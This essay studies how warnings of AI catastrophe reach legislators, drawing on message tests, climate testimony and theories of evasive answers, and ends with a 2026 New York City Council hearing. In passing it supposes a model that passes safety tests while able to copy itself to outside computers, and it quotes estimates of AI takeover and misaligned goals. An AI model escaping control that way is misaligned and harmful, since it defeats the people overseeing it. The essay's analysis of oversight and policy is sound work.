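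### A test of 18 messages about AI

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe now recommend a similar approach. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children, then use the resulting public pressure to win laws that also guard against extinction. The four authors came from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They say openly that they want to mobilise voters and that early warnings about AI moved them to act. So they have no obvious reason to want warnings about extinction to fail, but they do have an interest in finding messages that work and in showing that message testing is useful.

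They tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total.

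The method, called maximum difference scaling, scores messages relative to one another. In a simple version, a message that people see 100 times and choose as best 30 times and as worst 20 times would score plus 10%. A score of zero means people chose the message as best and worst equally often. People can't give every message top marks, which makes it easier to tell the messages apart.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, so wording seemed to matter less for that theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk came last.

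The ranking varied a little by age and politics. Existential risk was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract puts it last "across all demographics". Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Familiar harms did not always beat catastrophic ones in these results. Messages about AI-designed weapons that kill huge numbers of people did better than messages about familiar problems such as inequality or mental health. People may respond well to a warning of catastrophe when they can see who would cause it. That would fit Stone's theory, since a weapon has an owner with intentions, but the test was not designed to check this explanation.

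Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could also lower the average a lot. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so poorly that removing it raised the theme's average to about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style, but different messages about extinction might still have done better.

Another limitation is that people had to call one of the four messages the least effective, even if any of the four would have moved them to sign a petition. A message ranked last may still have persuaded some people. The test also measured what people said would move them to act, and nobody had to sign anything. It didn't include legislators, who can question the witness giving a warning.

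Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers that have no link to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies operate in the case of AI. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the nuclear record, because millions of Americans paid close attention to their own possible annihilation for about a decade. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in the nuclear era could draw on Hiroshima and on memories of the Second World War. They may be right, but then AI extinction messages fail mostly because people remember no comparable event, and much less because of a general fear of death.

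### The argument for translation

The case for turning catastrophic risk into familiar harms, as Trippenbach and colleagues make it, depends on five premises:

1. Legislators will not act against powerful AI companies unless voters consider AI an important issue.
2. Warnings about extinction will not make voters consider it important.
3. Warnings about jobs and children can.
4. Pressure over jobs and children can lead to broad rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.
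5. Those rules would also make a catastrophe less likely.

Arms control offers some evidence against the plausible claim that legislators need public pressure to act. Public interest in nuclear weapons was low when governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the first strategic arms agreements in 1972, which restricted missile launchers and anti-missile systems. Boyer thinks these agreements did little to slow the arms race, but the 1963 test ban treaty, which followed years of public alarm, did not dismantle any weapons either. Public pressure isn't always enough to get a law passed, and the Kids Online Safety Act has still not been enacted despite parents' campaigning.

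The message test reasonably supports the next two premises, at least for messages like the ones it used. But jobs may be a less useful topic than their high score suggests. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Children's safety did not have this problem, and voters of both parties cared about it. Google search interest in "AI regulation" rose with news of a teenager's suicide in August 2025, after staying close to zero through earlier warnings about extinction. Searches are a crude measure of concern, as acknowledged in the paper, and a burst of curiosity may not last.

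The step from public pressure to broad rules is much less certain. Trippenbach and colleagues compare it to how campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy merged into "the environment", but call the comparison a heuristic rather than a prediction. They also warn that a campaign could stall at age limits or parental controls, which calm the public without giving regulators lasting powers. The test ban followed something like this path. It removed the harm people could measure, and the public lost interest before governments had dealt with the rest.

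The most serious objection is to the final premise, because a rule designed for a familiar harm may address only that harm. Suppose Congress responds to the chatbot deaths by requiring a safety test before any model goes on sale. Examiners pose as unhappy teenagers and check that the model directs them to help. A model could pass every time and still be able to copy itself to outside computers or help someone make a pathogen. Because the test is required only before a sale, the rule would also miss a dangerous system that a company used privately. The company could bar users under 18 from its chatbot and keep training more powerful models, much as governments kept testing nuclear weapons by moving the tests underground.

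Trippenbach and colleagues reply, reasonably, that institutions can outlast the problems they were created to address. An agency with skilled examiners and a legal right to inspect models could later test for other dangers, and expanding it would be easier than creating a new one. Downs made a similar observation about agencies and programmes that survive after public interest fades. A legislature could also write a test for catastrophic risk into the first law. In May 2023, when Senator Kennedy asked for rules, Altman suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. A bill that began with chatbots and children could include that test with very little extra effort.

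But somebody has to ask for it, because the drafters will not think of it if every witness has talked only about harm to teenagers, and a company that wants a weaker bill can point out that nobody complained about models escaping. Restating a catastrophe as a familiar problem therefore seems most promising as a way to get a hearing, provided at least one witness then explains the catastrophe plainly and names the clause that would address it.

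## Understatement by experts, and the record of climate testimony

A witness asked to explain a catastrophe in plain terms may be unwilling. Reticence is an expert's tendency to state a risk more mildly in public than the evidence or the expert's own belief warrants. For example, a researcher might privately think there is a 10% chance that AI escapes human control, but write in a paper that nobody can exclude the possibility, and mention only "longer-term concerns" in five minutes before a committee. If a member then asks about jobs, the question doesn't displace a warning of catastrophe, because the researcher never gave the committee one.

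Climate change is a good subject for studying reticence because scientists have testified about it for decades, long enough to compare some of their forecasts with what happened.

### Why a scientist might hold back

James Hansen, who ran a NASA climate institute, became interested in scientific reticence while a lawyer for carmakers suing California's air regulator was questioning him. Hansen had said that the sea would probably rise more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The lawyer asked which glaciologists publicly agreed and demanded, "Name one!" Hansen (2007) recalls in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* that he couldn't, although scientists had told him in conversation and by email that they were deeply concerned.

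Hansen thinks scientists understate risks because caution is rewarded. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that global warming could make the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrate. Some scientists called him alarmist, and Hansen noticed that people considered them more authoritative. He believed they were also more successful at getting research money. After Hansen published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised the paper.

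His best evidence of a gap between private and public views comes from a 1989 article in the journal Science by Richard Kerr, a reporter who had attended a conference where scientists were annoyed with Hansen for telling Congress that greenhouse warming had begun. Participants told Kerr that in a secret ballot most of them would say the warming was probably there. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

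These anecdotes come from Hansen, who has a side in the dispute and admits that he could not see how to prove his case. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, points out that anyone with a doomsday theory can use the same argument to dismiss experts who disagree.

Still, honest warnings about unlikely disasters would damage an expert's reputation. Suppose an expert warns of ten separate disasters, correctly giving each a 10% chance of happening. About nine won't happen, and most people will remember nine false alarms, while an expert who said nothing will look wrong only once.

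### Forecasts and outcomes

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) collects earlier comparisons of climate forecasts with outcomes, which provide evidence that doesn't depend on what scientists say in private. Most of the forecasts came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The table gives some of the paper's cases, along with a false alarm about the ozone layer.

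| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 1990: temperature and sea level | Both rose less than forecast | Too alarming |
| IPCC, 2001: sea level rises by less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too mild |
| IPCC, 2001: range for temperature | Up 0.33°C in 16 years, in the upper part of the range | About right |
| Models in the IPCC's 2007 report: summer sea ice in the Arctic | Much faster loss, with record lows in 2007 and 2012 | Too mild |
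| NASA, February 1992: an Arctic ozone hole could form that spring | A warm late winter prevented it | Too alarming |

Brysse and colleagues concluded that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They argue that although a forecast can be wrong in either direction, scientists particularly fear false alarms. Statistical convention has the same bias. Researchers usually claim an effect only if chance alone would produce data at least as strong as theirs less than one time in 20, but they don't limit the chance of missing a real effect as strictly.

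The reaction to NASA's 1992 ozone warning shows how a false alarm can discourage further warnings. NASA had said only that a hole could form, and its chemistry was sound. The Washington Times accused the agency of crying wolf, and a scientist at another government agency compared the affair to Chicken Little. A NASA spokesman then said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers in 2009 that for many climate scenarios scientists' best guesses were worse than the figures in the IPCC's report.

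Political attacks could account for much of this caution, but Brysse and colleagues found a similar pattern in a dispute with no obvious political stakes. In the 1980s, geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, and one palaeontologist said that his colleagues preferred whichever explanation caused "minimum astonishment".

The evidence from forecasts is weaker than it first looks because several of the comparisons use the same data on sea level and temperature, so they can't count as independent confirmations. The researchers also had to rely on forecasts that someone had already chosen to check. RealClimate instead attributes the examples to a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. On this view, scientists leave out what they can't calculate, whether or not it is dramatic.

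The IPCC's 2007 forecast of sea level fits both explanations. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than computer models had predicted, but the IPCC assumed that the flow of the ice sheets would stay roughly constant, and forecast a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It could have used the models anyway with a caveat, made rough estimates by simpler methods, or presented its total as a probable minimum. Richard Alley, one of the authors, defended the decision by saying that "we don't know enough to give an answer". The IPCC explained that the figure excluded any rapid change in the ice, but Hansen found many news reports saying that the forecast had come down since 2001.

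Alley's reply is reasonable, but the published range came across as a mild forecast. In 2021 the IPCC projected a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres under very high emissions, and said it could not rule out almost two metres.

Hansen's alternative estimate may have been too high. He supposed that the ice sheets would add one centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that the amount added would double every decade, for a total of 511 centimetres after nine decades. He said he could not prove the doubling time, and satellites have since recorded heavy losses of ice but no doubling in the second decade. Experts who speak more freely are not always more accurate, and a committee that raised every cautious estimate would make some of them worse.

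Experts may understate AI risk more because they leave out what they can't calculate than because they fear sounding dramatic. Economists have models of unemployment, but nobody has a tested model of how an AI system would escape human control. A careful witness might therefore give figures for job losses and none for extinction, and the committee could conclude from the missing figure that the risk of extinction is small.

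### Hearings before 1988

Members of Congress heard about climate change long before it was well known. The historian Naomi Oreskes, a co-author of the forecasting study, has told senators that the subject came up in hearings before the Clean Air Act of 1970 (*Naomi Oreskes Testimony*). Hansen first testified in 1982, at a House hearing that Representative Al Gore organised.

Vedlitz, Lindquist and colleagues (2010), in *Utilization of Science-Based Information on Climate Change in Decision Making*, searched an archive of congressional records and found just two hearings on climate change from 1969 to 1984. The true number was probably higher, because their search terms, "climate change", "global warming" and "greenhouse gas", could have missed hearings that used older terms such as "carbon dioxide" or "the greenhouse effect". But vocabulary can't explain all of the increase that followed.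 They counted three hearings in 1987, eight in 1988 and 21 in 1989, and an average of about eight a year from 1990 to 2006.

Hansen's 1987 testimony received little press coverage, according to *Senate Hearing of James E. Hansen (1988)*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. The next summer brought drought, failed crops, dying livestock and fires in Yellowstone National Park. Senator Tim Wirth later said he had scheduled a hearing for a time of year when Washington was usually very hot.

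### Hansen's testimony of 23 June 1988

At that hearing, Hansen told senators that the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, and that he could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence". He also concluded that the effect was already large enough to make extreme events such as summer heat waves more likely (Hansen, 1988, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*).

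The original Associated Press report, republished for the anniversary (Associated Press, 2018), led with Hansen's statement that the greenhouse effect couldn't be blamed for that summer's drought and heat wave. He expected more like them in future, and put the chance that he was wrong about the cause of rising temperatures at 1%. Twenty years after his testimony, Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress* left out his distinction between one hot summer and a changing climate, and described him as saying that pollution was already causing droughts and heat waves.

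The heat, a familiar harm, drew attention to the hearing and seems to have helped the warning. Columbia Magazine reports that the hearing made headlines around the world and that bills to regulate carbon dioxide followed within weeks. But Hansen's main conclusions were about the detection of warming and the frequency of hot summers, not the collapse of an ice sheet or a society. The most famous climate warning given to Congress was therefore not a warning of catastrophe in the sense that matters for AI, and its success is only weak evidence that legislators will listen to one.

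Hansen's testimony was bold for its time, though, and some of his colleagues thought he had gone too far. The middle scenario of his 1988 computer model projected more warming than occurred over the next three decades, largely because it assumed more greenhouse gases than countries released. He was right about the direction and cause of the temperature change, but his critics had some reason to be cautious about the numbers.

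### The budget office's changes in 1989

Government scientists need approval for what they tell Congress. In the 1980s the White House Office of Management and Budget reviewed Hansen's statements through NASA headquarters. In *Testimony by James Hansen*, Hansen describes how he once objected to changes that weakened his conclusions. A NASA official told him he could testify as a private citizen in his own words, and he did.

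In May 1989 the budget office changed another of Hansen's statements, this time for a Senate subcommittee chaired by Gore. In the new conclusion, the cause of climate change was still unknown, according to Grist's *A climate hero*, and NASA headquarters told Hansen to accept the changes or not testify. The story reached the press before the hearing, and Gore accused officials of censoring science to protect a "do-nothing approach" (Los Angeles Times, *Gore Charges Censorship by White House*).

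The changes backfired. All three national television networks covered the hearing, and the budget office confirmed that it had made the edits, according to scholarship quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *May 8, 1989* (2026). But the case also shows that a transcript can mislead. If Hansen had kept quiet about the changes, readers of the printed statement would have attributed its caution to his own reticence.

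The budget office had an argument for changing Hansen's testimony. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stop Playing Global-Warming Word Games* said at the time that he gave computer projections more certainty than the science supported. The newspaper still condemned the changes because they made Hansen say things he did not believe. An official who thought the testimony too strong could have sent another witness to say so.

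### What witnesses told Congress

*Scientists' views and positions on global warming and climate change* (Liu, Vedlitz and colleagues, 2015), the largest study of climate testimony, covers 1,350 statements, 752 of them by scientists, from 253 hearings between 1969 and 2007. Two trained coders read each statement and recorded whether the witness thought climate change was happening, whether human activity was at least partly responsible, and whether the government should act.

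| Question | Scientists' statements with a clear position | Share of those answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is it happening? | 446 | 86% |
| Do humans cause it, at least in part? | 281 | 78% |
| Should the government act? | 614 | 96% |

Most of the scientists who did not answer yes to the first two questions were unsure. Only nine statements denied that the climate was changing. Liu and colleagues therefore reject the idea that members of Congress doubted climate change because scientists' testimony was evenly divided.

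In 471 of the 752 statements, or 63%, the scientist took no position on whether humans were responsible for climate change. Some of these scientists may have been reticent, and others may have been testifying about something else, such as farming or energy technology. The coding did not distinguish between these cases or record how severe a witness expected climate change to be. A scientist who predicted mild effects and one who predicted catastrophic ones would both have counted as a "yes".

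Party control affected who testified. When Democrats controlled both chambers, 89% of scientists' statements with a clear position said that climate change was happening, compared with 77% under Republican control. *Analyzing Climate Change Debates in the U.S. Congress* (Park, Liu and Vedlitz, 2014) found that Congress paid similar attention to the subject under both parties from 1976 to 2006. Democratic Congresses concentrated on scientific evidence and energy rules, while Republican ones called more industry witnesses and gave more attention to international negotiations and the economic cost of new policies.

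Some of the scientists who doubted the evidence had help reaching Congress. McCright and Dunlap (2003), in *Defeating Kyoto*, studied conservative think tanks from 1990 to 1997 and found close ties between them and a small group of sceptical scientists also known for links to the fossil fuel industry. These scientists became more visible in hearings and newspapers after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, but they remained a minority of the scientists who testified. Their small number may not have mattered much, because a member of Congress who wanted to call the science unsettled needed only one witness to cite.

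### Whether the worst case got lost

None of these studies counted how often witnesses raised the risk of climate catastrophe, so they can't show how often that testimony was displaced. *A natural language processing approach*, a 2025 study of how members of Congress talk about climate change, offers an indirect clue. It reports a gradual increase in fatalistic language in both parties. That is hard to reconcile with a steady drift toward milder subjects, though a member can sound hopeless about the climate without discussing the worst case.

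Much of the research may have left out the worst case to begin with. In 2021 Florian Jehn and colleagues used software to count how often IPCC reports mention each level of warming, and compared the counts with how likely each level was. Warming of 3°C or more got less attention than its probability warranted. In a later count, Jehn and colleagues found that the reports' focus had shifted toward lower temperatures. One likely reason is that governments had asked about lower temperatures, because the 2015 Paris Agreement had set goals of 1.5°C and 2°C.

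Luke Kemp and colleagues drew on this work in "Climate Endgame" (2022), which argued that scientists had dangerously neglected the possibility of climate change leading to worldwide societal collapse or human extinction. They suggested that the culture of erring on the side of least drama partly explained this neglect. They proposed a special IPCC report on catastrophic climate change and a research programme on extreme warming and its knock-on effects, such as famine and war.

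Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that scientists should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risks. They argued that climate research already relied too heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Kemp and colleagues answered that the risks were plausible and still neglected.

Both sides may be right about what they counted. A study can assume very high emissions and estimate the damage to wheat harvests without examining whether hungry countries would go to war. Such a study adds to the research on extreme scenarios but not on collapse. The critics' point still matters for testimony, because a witness who presents an unlikely scenario as the expected future overstates the danger.

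Climate scientists also disagree about which part of the range of possible outcomes to stress in public. According to Quartz, Michael Mann complained that colleagues such as Gavin Schmidt concentrate on the middle of the range, when a scientific response should give serious weight to "the dark side of the curve". A witness with five minutes can give both the most likely outcome and the chance of a much worse one. A summary that omits the second figure may be honest, but it gives the committee no catastrophic outcome to discuss.

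### Understatement, opposition or displacement

A weak response to climate warnings could have at least three causes, each leaving different evidence. If experts understated the danger, their testimony should be milder than what they said in private or what later happened. If organised opposition was the cause, we should find witnesses, officials or campaigns disputing the warning or trying to weaken it. If more familiar harms displaced the warning, we should see this in the transcripts of individual exchanges.

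Organised opposition is the best-supported explanation for the failure to pass climate laws. Congress had plenty of warnings by the 1990s, and most scientists who took a position told it to act. The timing also fits. AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* dates Republican hostility to environmental policy to after 1990, and notes that the Senate approved the United Nations climate treaty in 1992 without needing a roll-call vote. Opposition then grew during the years that McCright and Dunlap studied. By 2019, Congress had held more than 600 climate hearings and considered hundreds of bills, but Brulle and Aronczyk, in *Environmental Countermovements* (2019), still found no meaningful action to curb the effects of climate change.

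A conservative campaign can't explain everything, however. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from mandatory cuts or would seriously harm the American economy. Every Democrat present voted with the Republicans, and many senators of both parties seem to have worried about jobs and energy prices at home.

That worry about the economy was mostly open disagreement about the remedy, although it resembles displacement. The senators named their conditions, and supporters of a treaty could argue with them. *Understanding Political Discourse on Climate Change in U.S. Congressional Hearings* describes a similar dispute from 2005 to 2008, when witnesses largely agreed about the science but not about the economic effects of regulation. The job losses that senators feared in 1997 would have come from acting on the warning, and a senator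 who raises that kind of loss is usually responding to the warning. In AI hearings, the job losses come from the technology itself, so a senator who raises them may no longer be addressing the warning.

Some opponents tried to change the subject. McCright and Dunlap borrow the term "diversionary reframing" from research on offshore oil drilling. In that case, the industry and its regulator promoted the benefits of drilling and drew attention away from critics' objections. Diversionary reframing is deliberate displacement, but how often it happened in climate hearings is unknown.

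Familiar concerns probably did lower the priority of climate change. In 2009 and 2010, Vedlitz and colleagues held 17 interviews with federal officials, congressional staff and interest groups. Some interviewees said climate change was not a priority for every legislator because it did not affect every American's daily life, but that is closer to neglect than to displacement.

Linking climate change to familiar subjects may even have helped. Vedlitz and colleagues also coded 608 newspaper articles. The odds that an article proposed a solution were about three times as high if it linked climate change to energy, and less than half as high if it presented the issue as one of scientific research and uncertainty. Articles about power stations are more likely to mention a remedy anyway, so the link to energy may not have caused the difference. Still, the pattern fits translation better than displacement,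 because cleaner energy would reduce warming.

There is good evidence that understatement shaped what the IPCC published, and weaker evidence that it shaped what witnesses told Congress. The IPCC needs agreement among many scientists and governments, while a witness speaks alone. Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups understate more than individuals do. If so, testimony might be franker than the reports it draws on.

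Opposition can also produce understatement. Under President George W. Bush, White House officials demanded extra qualifying words in an Environmental Protection Agency climate text and removed a statement that climate change has global consequences for health and the environment, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Alters EPA Scientific Document on Climate Change*. Letting scientists submit their testimony without political approval would help more than giving them courage, which would not have fixed that text.

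### Mild testimony about AI

There is little evidence on whether AI experts speak more mildly to legislators than elsewhere. Sam Altman did in May 2023, when he described his worst fear to senators only vaguely. Two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

Altman runs a company that Congress could regulate, so his caution may have little to do with the scientific habits that Brysse and colleagues describe. It is also easier to sign a sentence that other people wrote than to defend a prediction under questioning. Some scientists have been much more direct. Yoshua Bengio warned a Senate subcommittee about losing control of AI in July 2023 and has published his own estimate of the danger.

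A better test would resemble the secret ballot that Kerr's scientists imagined. Researchers could ask AI witnesses confidentially, before they testify, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and then compare the answers with their written and spoken testimony. If witnesses who privately put the chance at 10% mentioned only vague long-term concerns, reticence would be a serious problem in AI hearings. If they gave the committee the same figure, researchers would have to examine the questions and replies that followed to explain why the discussion moved on.

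## Evasive answers by witnesses

Even when a committee asks directly about catastrophe, a witness can evade the question by appearing to respond without giving the information requested. For example, a senator might ask the head of an AI company how likely its systems are to cause human extinction, and the executive might spend a minute praising the company's safety team without giving an estimate.

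Three other kinds of reply can look like evasion. An executive who has never estimated the chance of catastrophe and says so is honestly ignorant. One who won't discuss an incident because of a lawsuit is showing legal caution, and the senator at least knows the question hasn't been answered. One who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% but calls it "small" is being reticent.

The same words can fit more than one of these descriptions. A witness who says "I don't know" is being honest if they have no estimate, but evasive if they wrote one down last week. Motives are hard to judge from a transcript, so it makes sense to classify replies by their wording and to accuse a witness of hiding something only with outside evidence, such as an earlier interview or an internal memo.

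### Eleven ways of not replying

The psychologists Peter Bull and Kate Mayer published a well-known list of 11 kinds of non-reply in "How Not to Answer Questions in Political Interviews" (1993). They studied eight television interviews from the 1987 British general election, four with the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and four with the Labour leader, Neil Kinnock. Both politicians left more than half of the questions unanswered. The table gives an invented example of each kind of non-reply, in response to a question about how likely a company's AI is to cause human extinction.

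| Type of non-reply | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Ignores the question | "We opened an office in your state this spring." |
| Acknowledges it without answering | "That's a very important question, Senator." |
| Questions the question | "What do you mean by extinction?" |
| Attacks the question | "That's science fiction." |
| Attacks the questioner | "You voted against every safety bill this year." |
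| Declines to answer | "I can't discuss that during a lawsuit." |
| Makes a political point | "America has to stay ahead of China." |
| Gives an incomplete answer | "It won't happen with the model on sale today." |
| Repeats an earlier answer | "As I told your colleague, we test every model." |
| Claims to have answered already | "I've dealt with that." |
| Apologises | "I'm sorry, I wish I could give you a figure." |

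Thatcher and Kinnock both relied most on making political points, though Thatcher was more willing to attack the interviewer. The list covers more than evasion, because it includes open refusals. It also gives little information about where the conversation goes next. For example, a reply about jobs might be an incomplete answer if the question was about AI's dangers in general, or a political point if the witness uses it to promote a retraining scheme.

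### How speakers change the subject

"Answers and Evasions" (2001), the sociologist Steven Clayman's study of how public figures handle journalists' questions, distinguishes how much of the answer is missing from how far the speaker moves away from the question. Someone who says "no comment" withholds the answer but stays on the subject, while someone who responds to a question about extinction with a speech about jobs also changes the subject.

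Some speakers change the subject openly. They ask permission, promise to be brief, or argue that something else matters more. The interviewer can then object, and everyone can see that the first question is still unanswered.

Others hide the change of subject, sometimes by repeating words from the question so that the reply sounds like a continuation of it. If a senator asks about the greatest danger from the systems a company is building, the executive might begin, "The greatest danger is that we fail to prepare our workers." Another method is to restate the question slightly differently and answer the new version. Senator Blumenthal did this on Altman's behalf in May 2023.

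### When every direct answer is costly

*Equivocal Communication* (1990), by Janet Beavin Bavelas and three fellow researchers, proposes that people evade a question when every direct answer would be bad in some way. In one of its examples, a friend gives someone an ugly present and asks whether they like it. Saying yes would be a lie and saying no would hurt the friend, so most people say something vague about how thoughtful the friend was.

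Bavelas and colleagues gave people situations like this one, along with versions in which a direct answer would do no harm. Judges rated each reply on whether it gave the speaker's own view, had a clear meaning, addressed the person who asked, and answered the question. People were much vaguer when every direct answer would do harm, and they seldom told outright lies. On this theory, evasion depends more on the situation than on the speaker's character.

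Any direct answer about the chance of human extinction can cause trouble for an executive testifying under oath. If the executive says 10%, the committee will ask why the company is still building the technology, and a plaintiff's lawyer may quote the figure for years. If the executive says one in a million, someone will ask for the calculation, and the company will look dishonest if a colleague has publicly given a higher number. An executive who says that nobody knows seems to admit that the company is building something it can't assess. Talking about jobs or safety work instead carries almost no risk if the committee doesn't notice the change of subject.

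Being under oath deters evasive answers less than one might expect. The film producer Samuel Bronston was under oath at a bankruptcy hearing when a lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for years. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a literally true answer to a different question was not perjury, even if the witness meant to mislead, and that the lawyer was responsible for noticing the evasion and asking again.

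A witness under subpoena who refuses outright to answer a relevant question from a congressional committee can be prosecuted for contempt, so refusing can be riskier than evading. A reluctant executive therefore has some legal reason to avoid both lies and refusals, and to talk about something true and related instead.

A weakness of the theory is that almost any answer can seem damaging to a witness once they have avoided giving it. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to judge how damaging an answer would be without looking at the reply. They could also compare the same person's answers when a direct answer would be more or less damaging, for instance before and after leaving a company.

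### The dodge experiments

Evasion is only useful if listeners miss it or don't mind. Todd Rogers and Michael Norton tested this in four experiments for "The Artful Dodger" (2011). People followed a staged political debate in which a candidate explained why America needed universal health care. Every group heard the same answer, but the moderator's question was about health care, illegal drug use or terrorism, depending on the group. Any difference in how the groups judged the candidate therefore had to come from how well the answer matched the question.

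Many people who heard the question about drugs didn't notice that the candidate had answered a different one, and they rated him about as highly as people who heard him asked about health care. The question about terrorism had less to do with his answer, and people who heard it noticed the dodge more often and thought less of him for it.

Rogers and Norton attribute the result to what listeners pay attention to. People watching a debate are usually deciding whether they like and trust the speaker, and few check each sentence against the question. Participants who were told to concentrate on whether the answers were relevant caught more dodges. Detection also improved when the text of the question stayed on screen during the reply.

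In a further experiment, listeners preferred a candidate who smoothly answered a similar question over one who answered the actual question but stumbled over the words. This is discouraging for a scientist asked about extinction, since an honest answer is likely to be full of hesitations and qualifications.

The participants were not legislators and had little reason to care about the answers. A senator who has just asked a question should remember it better than someone watching a video, and staff can read the transcript afterwards. But a senator with only five minutes may be reading the next question while the witness speaks. The experimental results probably apply more to the audience at home than to the committee.

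An answer about jobs may be hard to recognise as a dodge because jobs and extinction both fall under AI's dangers, much as drug use and health care both fall under social policy. Job losses are also serious, so a witness who talks about them with feeling can seem candid. A more specific question should make the dodge easier to notice. If a member asks what worries the witness most about AI, unemployment is a possible answer, and a listener would need other evidence to know that the witness fears something worse. A paragraph about retraining is much more obviously out of place when the member has asked for the probability that AI kills everyone.

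Nobody seems to have run the experiment with AI, but it would be simple. Researchers could record one answer about jobs and play it after a question about jobs, extinction, AI's dangers in general, or immigration. If listeners noticed the dodge as often after the extinction question as after the immigration question, the similarity of the subjects would not explain why such dodges succeed.

### Software that looks for evasion

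In "I Never Said That" (2024), Konstantinos Thomas and colleagues assembled more than 3,000 questions and answers from interviews with US presidents. Reporters often ask several things at once, so the researchers first split these questions into single ones. They then sorted the answers into clear replies, ambivalent replies and clear non-replies, and divided these into nine finer types. The ambivalent types include dodging, where the speaker ignores the question, and deflection, where the speaker starts on the subject and then moves to a different point. The non-replies include claiming ignorance.

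The same collection was used for a 2026 contest in SemEval, an annual series of tests for language software. The best system scored 0.89 at sorting replies into the three broad groups and 0.68 at identifying the nine types. These scores, called macro-F1, combine two kinds of accuracy, precision and recall. If a program labels ten replies as dodges and is right about eight, but the interviews contain 16 dodges, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%. F1 is twice the product of these numbers divided by their sum, or 0.62 in this example. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the categories, with rare categories counting as much as common ones.

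Software can distinguish answers from non-answers fairly well, but it is less reliable at identifying how someone avoided answering. Stronger models may already do better, but they will still have to learn from labels that people often disagree on.

For AI hearings, the categories that software uses to classify answers are a bigger problem than its accuracy scores. Even an accurate program would classify an honest "I don't know" as a non-reply, although it can be the correct answer to a question about extinction. For now, software would be most useful for searching thousands of pages for exchanges that a person should read.

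### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council asked several AI companies directly how large the catastrophic risk was. The hearing was the first since 2022 in which all 51 members could take part, and they had ten AI bills to consider (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). The bills covered subjects such as rewards for whistleblowers, outside checks on AI systems, deepfakes and the effect of algorithms on jobs.

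The council had already called witnesses who gave frank warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic the month before, said humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three" (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said the companies were already poor at noticing when an AI system's goals had gone wrong.

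OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent current staff. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each of them to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer, whose reply began "I don't know". Dwyer added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable", and that "we should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control.

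Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer then repeated that the percentage didn't matter, that "the commitment to safety" did, and that OpenAI had that commitment.

Dwyer's first reply combines several of Bull and Mayer's types. Dwyer declined to give a number, attacked the question as beside the point and stated a policy. But Dwyer changed the subject openly and gave a reason, which allowed Menin to object. The reply was not displacement, because the coding scheme described earlier for AI hearings counts "I don't know" as an answer, and nobody had moved the discussion to a familiar harm.

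The second reply was more evasive. Dwyer's first reply had set a condition for training a model, and the council could have asked whether OpenAI met it. A "commitment to safety" is much harder to check, and every company at the hearing could claim to have one.

Meta's Shane Cahill replied that he did not have the precise quantifiable framework in front of him, according to BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'*. Menin said it was "troubling at best" that the companies could not quantify such serious risks. Unlike Dwyer's reply, Cahill's suggests that a framework exists. The council can ask Meta for it, and if Meta has none, the reply was misleading.

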